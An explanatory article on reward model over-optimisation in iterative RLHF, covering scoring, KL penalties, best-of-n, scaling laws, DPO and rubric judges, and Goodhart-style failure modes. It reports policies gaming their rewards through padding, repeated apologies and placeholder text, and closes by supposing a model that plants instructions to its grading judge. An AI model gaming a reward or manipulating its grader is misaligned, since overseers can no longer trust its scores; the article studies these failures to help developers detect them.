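# Reward model over-optimisation, and whether a reward model can say when to stop iterative RLHF

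## What is a reward model, and how is it used in iterative RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, most people can pick the better of two replies, even though hardly anyone could write down a formula for a helpful one. Asking a person about every answer during training would be far too slow, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model predicts people would prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in 2020 and to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

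*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Reward models matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, helpfulness or the quality of a summary. They imperfectly approximate human judgement, and a developer who trains against one for too long gets a language model that gives worse answers even as its reward score rises. To avoid this problem, called over-optimisation, the developer needs to know when to stop training.

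### The loop

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote, producing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT.

The SFT model then generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller chooses between them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers four to nine responses at once and asked for a ranking, which is quicker than asking about each pair separately because one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

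These comparisons are the training data for the reward model. It is usually a language model too, often a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer (which predicts the next token) replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and response.

The next step is to train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole response without a person reading it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most of the early work uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which raises the probability of tokens that led to a better score than a separate value network had predicted, and lowers it for tokens that led to a worse one. PPO also clips each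 update so that no single step moves the policy far from the version that generated the responses.

In a single pass through these steps, the reward model is trained only on the SFT model's responses. Training the policy moves its responses away from these, so the reward model then scores text unlike anything in its training data. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this problem is worst at high scores, because most of the initial model's outputs scored low.

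Iterative RLHF is the usual remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents it as an algorithm. In round *k*, the policy from round *k* − 1 generates a pair of responses to each prompt, and labellers compare them. The developer trains a reward model on the new comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds, and then trains a policy against that reward model. In the version in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the two responses in a pair may come from different policies.

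Anthropic named the procedure "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). "Online" is a little misleading, because Anthropic trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing to train the same one. It did so roughly once a week, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). Real projects often don't follow the algorithm exactly. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT came from supervised models, and only some came from policies trained with PPO. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept changing their data collection and training as labels accumulated, instead of repeating a fixed sequence of steps.

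### From comparisons to a score

Labellers supply choices and the reward model outputs numbers. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%; a lead of 2 points gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the labellers' choices, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

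A reward model never fits human preferences perfectly, partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

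Only the difference r(A) − r(B) appears in the formula, so the scores have no fixed zero. If one reward model scores two responses 4.0 and 3.0, and another scores them −2.0 and −3.0, both predict a 73% preference for the first response, and no set of comparisons between the two responses could favour either model. A score of 4.0 is therefore meaningless without another score to compare it with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley–Terry score is also not the probability that a response is correct, and that getting that probability requires a calibration step. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw scores as amounts of quality.

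Researchers work around this by choosing a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the starting policy's average score to 0 and also rescaled the scores, because scores from two reward models can have the same zero point but different spreads. Without such an adjustment, a developer running iterative RLHF cannot join the score curves from successive rounds into one continuous curve. If the average score is 4.0 at the end of one round and 1.5 at the start of the next, the drop may be due entirely to the change in reward model.

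The zero point of the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the training comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and nothing to the responses to another, and still fit the data equally well. These offsets cancel when comparing two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) if the same reward model scores both on the same prompts, but the higher-scoring checkpoint may still not be the better one.

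### KL distance and the penalised objective

Developers also need a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, or KL distance for short. With π for the trained policy and π₀ for the SFT model, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y that π generates, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt. The logarithm is natural and the unit is the nat. The distance is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the SFT model would rarely have given. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* has a helpful special case. Take a policy that behaves like the original except that it keeps sampling until a response falls in some chosen set. Its KL distance is minus the logarithm of the original probability of that set. If the SFT model lands in the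 set 1% of the time, the distance is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

KL distance enters the training objective itself. In the usual recipe the policy does not maximise the reward model's score alone but

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The average of the second term is β times the KL distance, so β sets the price of moving away from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. How well it does the latter is a matter for experiment. The penalty is separate from the clipping inside PPO: clipping holds the policy near its own previous version, which moves along with training, whereas the penalty ties it to an SFT model that stays frozen.

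The objective has an exact solution, set out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* by Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024). The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If β is 0.5, training to this ideal would multiply the odds of a response over one that scores 1 point lower by e², or about 7.4. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ideal policy, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that suits one reward model may not suit the next. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001, at which the ideal policy would almost always give the top-scoring response to each prompt. A real policy doesn't reach that extreme, mostly because training ends first.

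### Best-of-n

A developer can also optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like it for experiments because it is simple and because a formula gives its KL distance from the original policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL distance is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

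The distance grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses per prompt, so heavier optimisation calls for reinforcement learning.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL distance, although papers had treated it as exact for some years. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL distance for this model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The argument above fails here because u cannot vary smoothly when there are only two outputs. The formula is close when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples, which is a fair assumption for long answers to open questions but not for prompts with a one-word answer.

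### Three jobs for one score

Developers can use a reward model's score in three ways. It can serve as a training signal, which the reinforcement-learning algorithm uses to update the policy. Developers can also score several checkpoints and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the score as a stopping signal by watching it during a run to decide whether to continue.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs (passes through the data), although the loss on validation data began to worsen after one. More epochs raised both the reward model's score and human ratings, and the team picked the final SFT model by its score. The score was a better guide than the loss, and it was still an independent measure because the SFT models hadn't been trained to raise it. Policy checkpoints from a PPO run have been trained to raise the score, so the highest-scoring checkpoint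 will tend to be one of the last, whether or not the answers have improved. Testing the checkpoints on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the same reward model scores the answers.

The reward model's score is appealing as a stopping signal because training already computes it for every response, so a developer can plot the average at each step with almost no extra work. Human comparisons take labellers' time, and their results arrive later. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeller hours. Checking a run can also take many comparisons, because neighbouring checkpoints differ little. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from one of 50%, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons per pair of checkpoints.

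Gao and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward from the gold reward. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the policy trains on. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, either human preference or, where that costs too much, a larger reward model standing in for people. OpenAI adds that even human preferences can fail to capture what matters. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Every update in the run targets the proxy reward, so a rise in it shows that the optimiser is working but is weak evidence about the gold reward. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the gold reward first rose and then fell. A plateau in the proxy reward doesn't show when to stop either, because it means only that the optimiser has stopped finding ways to raise the score, and the best checkpoint may have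 come much earlier in the run.

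## How does true quality change as a policy is optimised against a reward model?

True quality usually rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps going up. Stiennon and colleagues showed this in 2020. They used PPO to train a series of summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed near the SFT model and others moved far from it. Human labellers compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit posters' own. Policies that had moved a little wrote better summaries than the SFT model, but as policies moved further, their summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions and eventually got worse. At the largest distances from the SFT model, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

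Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy about 250 nats from the SFT model. The summaries are long, poor and full of quirks, but they still give the rough gist of the posts.

Over-optimisation also happens with metrics that are not learned, such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to pick the summary with the highest ROUGE score, with n up to 2,048, human preference peaked sooner than it did with their reward models, and at a much lower level. A better measure of quality can therefore be optimised further before true quality starts to fall.

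### Replacing people with a larger reward model

Human judgements cost too much to trace this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of labellers and treated its scores as true quality. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n separately, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, because in their tests a penalty left a wider gap between the proxy and gold scores.

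Scores for single questions change less smoothly than the averages in this experiment. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. At n = 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

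So the gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its data. It doesn't measure any gap between those labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. In real RLHF, that gap adds to the drift.

### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let R be the gold reward, counted from the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit their curves:

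best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and are fitted to the data. They differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly it falls below that initial trend.

The distance d is the square root of KL because KL behaves like a squared distance. Doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles the reward gained but roughly quadruples the KL, so reward is at first nearly linear in d. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had reported a near-linear relation between reward and d in its own RLHF runs. The proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment also became roughly linear in d at larger distances, although no simple formula predicted them well. The proxy curve does not show where gold reward peaks.

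Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of training, since its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but when the team tried this, predictions at larger distances were substantially worse.

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it correctly predicted new data. The team chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the results followed the curve. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning law to the early part of each run and extrapolated it to the rest, but this is a weaker test because they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

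### Where the peak falls

Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b).

(One figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

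d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·d.

The height follows because a − b·log d equals b at that point.

Here is an example for reinforcement learning with invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.3:

| d | KL distance (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 13 | 169 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer doesn't need to stop at exactly the right moment. Stopping anywhere between 64 and 169 nats loses only about 3% of the peak. But by 400 nats the policy has lost a third of the gain, and by 784 nats it is no better than the SFT model.

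With a = 1 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is a KL distance of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400. At n = 60,000 the gold reward is still 1.16. The gain would disappear completely at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With coefficients like these, severe over-optimisation through best-of-n would take an impractical number of samples, but a developer can reach large distances with reinforcement learning just by leaving the run going.

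The exponential in the reinforcement-learning formula also makes the peak hard to forecast. Lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to 403 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0, yet the two curves differ by only 8% at 9 nats. A developer who fitted the law to the start of a run would need very precise gold scores to predict where the peak will be.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

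A policy can be optimised further against a larger reward model before its true quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy and the data fixed. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, and b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which makes the peak in true quality later and higher. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The researchers could therefore predict the peak for one size of reward model from the results for others. They attribute the b term mostly to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those it was trained on.

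Gold reward also rose with the number of training comparisons, and generally faster for larger reward models, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 did substantially better. The coefficients a and b didn't follow as clean a trend with data as they did with model size, so the experiment gives no formula for how much optimisation a given dataset allows. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

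Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though only two sizes were tested. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating their reward model, which the models they tested were not.

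### Why KL distance cannot compare optimisers

In the two invented examples, true quality peaks at about 6 nats of KL with best-of-n and about 106 with reinforcement learning. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given improvement, and more to reach a given amount of damage.

Best-of-n only picks among responses that the starting policy already gives, and its KL distance grows with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy in small steps that build on each other, and without a penalty its KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL distance measures how much the policy has changed, and only part of that change is optimisation against the reward model. For example, a policy might come to prefer one synonym over another, which adds to the KL distance without affecting quality. A tiny change in the right place,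 however, can alter behaviour a great deal.

Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when compared by proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policies were further from the SFT model. Gao and colleagues later found a similar relation between proxy and gold scores for the two methods, though PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, and then reached a higher peak gold score.

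A KL limit that worked for best-of-n is therefore no guide to when a PPO run should end. A limit may also not carry over from one reinforcement-learning set-up to another if one of them changes the policy more in ways that don't affect the reward. KL distance is still useful within a single method and set-up, because gold reward peaked at consistent distances there.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

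Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because the policy in effect serves as its own. Solving the formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty for the reward gives β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels, and adjusts the policy to fit the labellers' choices.

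Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, even though these have no separate score for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

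Win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. In runs with a weak constraint on KL, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

The cause probably differs from the one in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the compared responses change relative to each other, so it does not limit the probability of responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the SFT model, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the loss, including one that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged.

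Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, did about as well. Their results support a rise and fall in d but don't favour the logarithmic form over the quadratic. They also checked whether ordinary training statistics could identify the good checkpoints, but among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward was clearly related to win rate.

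### Rubrics and hand-written scores

Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses, in place of a trained reward model. In rubric-based training, the judge checks each response against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested it on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench-Hard, and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers. They treated the stronger model's grades as gold.

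The gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues point out that a lenient judge alone would not produce this pattern. A constant bias moves a curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge might still have errors that grow as the answers change. But the decline seems to have been real, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to a science question ran to the length limit.

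The paper's remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Dropping criteria is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", from being rewarded every time. With half the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science ones. Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more. Dropping 60% made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

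These gains come mostly from a slower decline. The best score at any point in training was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it in medicine, and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given better results than training on with dropout. That peak was about 1 point above the dropout run's average over steps 400 to 600 in medicine and about 10 points above it in science, where the dropout run had fallen to about 53% by step 600. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is. Each condition was run only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

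True quality doesn't always rise at first. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model of the same size on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned reward model, and it counted only citations, legal jargon and length, with no credit for correct answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In Gao and colleagues' laws, this means the coefficient *a* was about zero, so the only good stopping point was before training began.

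True reward stayed flat in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, but accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 7%. They scored a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, the model got half of the questions right and most of the rest wrong, so its average reward was close to zero. After training, it gave a properly formatted answer only 11% of the time, and its average was again close to zero. Accuracy fell because it counts a missing answer as a failure. A gold measure can therefore miss over-optimisation if it gives the same average to a model that guesses and one that doesn't answer.

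The 256-token limit on responses may partly explain the collapse. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, and the reward for length pushed responses up to the limit, which cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk did not test the trained model with a higher limit, so it is unclear whether it had also learned to avoid answering.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula linking the size of the preference dataset to the amount of optimisation it allows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a KL distance of at most K, and M comparisons are available, its average gain in gold reward is at most

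σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines a limit from KL distance with a limit from the data. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and picking it takes a KL distance of about log n nats, so a distance of K nats allows a gain of about σ√(2K). The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. However well a developer uses the comparisons, the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M.

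Increasing the KL distance much beyond log(pM) therefore brings no further gain that the data can support. This limit grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, so doubling the number of comparisons adds 0.7 nats. Ignoring p, 600 comparisons support about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6, so 500 times as much data roughly doubles the useful KL distance and raises the greatest possible gain by about 40%.

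Aouad and colleagues tested the link with data using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms are indistinguishable for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. They added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the result may not hold for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

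The formula is an upper limit that levels off once K passes log(1 + 2pM). It does not predict the fall in quality, which depends on the mistakes a particular reward model makes. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy, and did not train any policies. For the 90,000 comparisons behind most of Gao and colleagues' reward models, log M is 11.4. Stopping a PPO run at that KL distance would be a poor choice, because much of PPO's KL distance comes from changes that do not increase the reward.

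## Why do reward models fail on the outputs that score highest?

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Choosing responses by score therefore favours both good responses and overrated ones. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure diverges from the goal behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several of these often occur together. Gao and colleagues used the same four categories to interpret their experiments on reward models.

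### Regressional: selecting for noise

Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus random error. For example, a reward model might give slightly different scores to two summaries that differ only in their choice of synonyms. Best-of-n picks the summary with the highest score, which tends to be one that is good and whose wording happened to raise its score, so it is usually worse than its score suggests.

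Write X for true quality and Z for the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, then, as Gao and colleagues show,

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

with both gains measured from the average. If X has a variance of 4 and Z a variance of 1, the factor is 0.8, and a response that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better. If the error variance is also 4, the same response is only 2.5 points better.

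The factor is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means higher expected quality. Noise of this kind makes the gains in quality smaller than the gains in score, but it can't make quality fall. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed must come from something else, or from noise that breaks the formula's assumptions.

One way to break them is with extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true quality, the proxy and true quality are negatively correlated among the top scores. Another way is for the error to be larger on bad responses than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed this case for questions with checkable answers. In their model, the scores of right answers are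 normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy improves at small n and eventually falls towards zero, because the very highest scores go to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

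Suppose right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than wrong answers' scores. The formula gives an n of about 3,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but only about 7 if it is 1.5. Yet a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. The formula is only a rough guide, especially at small n, but it shows that two reward models with similar accuracy on pairs can withstand very different amounts of selection.

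### Extremal: leaving the region with data

In the extremal case, a relationship that held for ordinary responses stops holding for extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers for which longer is better. The reward model extends the pattern to all lengths, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimised policies gave very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

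*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change as optimisation increases, so good results early in a run are weak evidence that later results will be good.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in gold reward to extremal effects. They found that gold reward peaked later with larger reward models, which fits this view if larger models extrapolate better. But they did not measure errors on familiar and unfamiliar responses separately.

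Quality can also fall when the policy favours outputs that were already common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs. The starting policy produces a worthless one half the time, but the proxy scores it 0.90 out of 1. Best-of-n makes this output even more common, and true quality falls from the start. The example is arithmetic rather than an experiment on a language model, but it shows that staying close to the starting policy is not always safe.

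### Causal: the case of length

A feature can correlate with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model trained on people's choices may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A policy can then raise its score by writing more without adding information.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from response length. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with automatically generated labels). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also ran PPO without a reward model, using a reward that depended only on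 how close a response came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT model, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

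The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. The language models that judged these comparisons may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer text than the length-only policy did, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

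Balancing the training data so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter helped only on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat normal PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

Later work has found length bias in both directions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and LLM judges preferred the more verbose response 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases it tested, they disagreed with most people in 39.4% of cases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five LLM judges favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school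 mathematics and found a length bias in every one. Several of the newer models penalised long answers, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Penalising length during RLHF can also shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that shorter answers leave out hedges, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, reward-model accuracy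 dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

Length is the best-studied example, but there are others. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and a policy that kept apologising until training collapsed. In a translation experiment in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), the reward for an ellipsis was always close to the maximum, and more than three-quarters of the policy's translations eventually contained one.

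### Adversarial: exploiting the scorer on purpose

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category involves a second agent that has its own goals and takes the measure into account when it acts. Their example is the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A language model would fit this category if it inferred that an LLM judge was grading it and put instructions to the judge in its answer. The apologising policy probably doesn't fit, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely and so can produce endless apologies without the policy representing the reward model at all.

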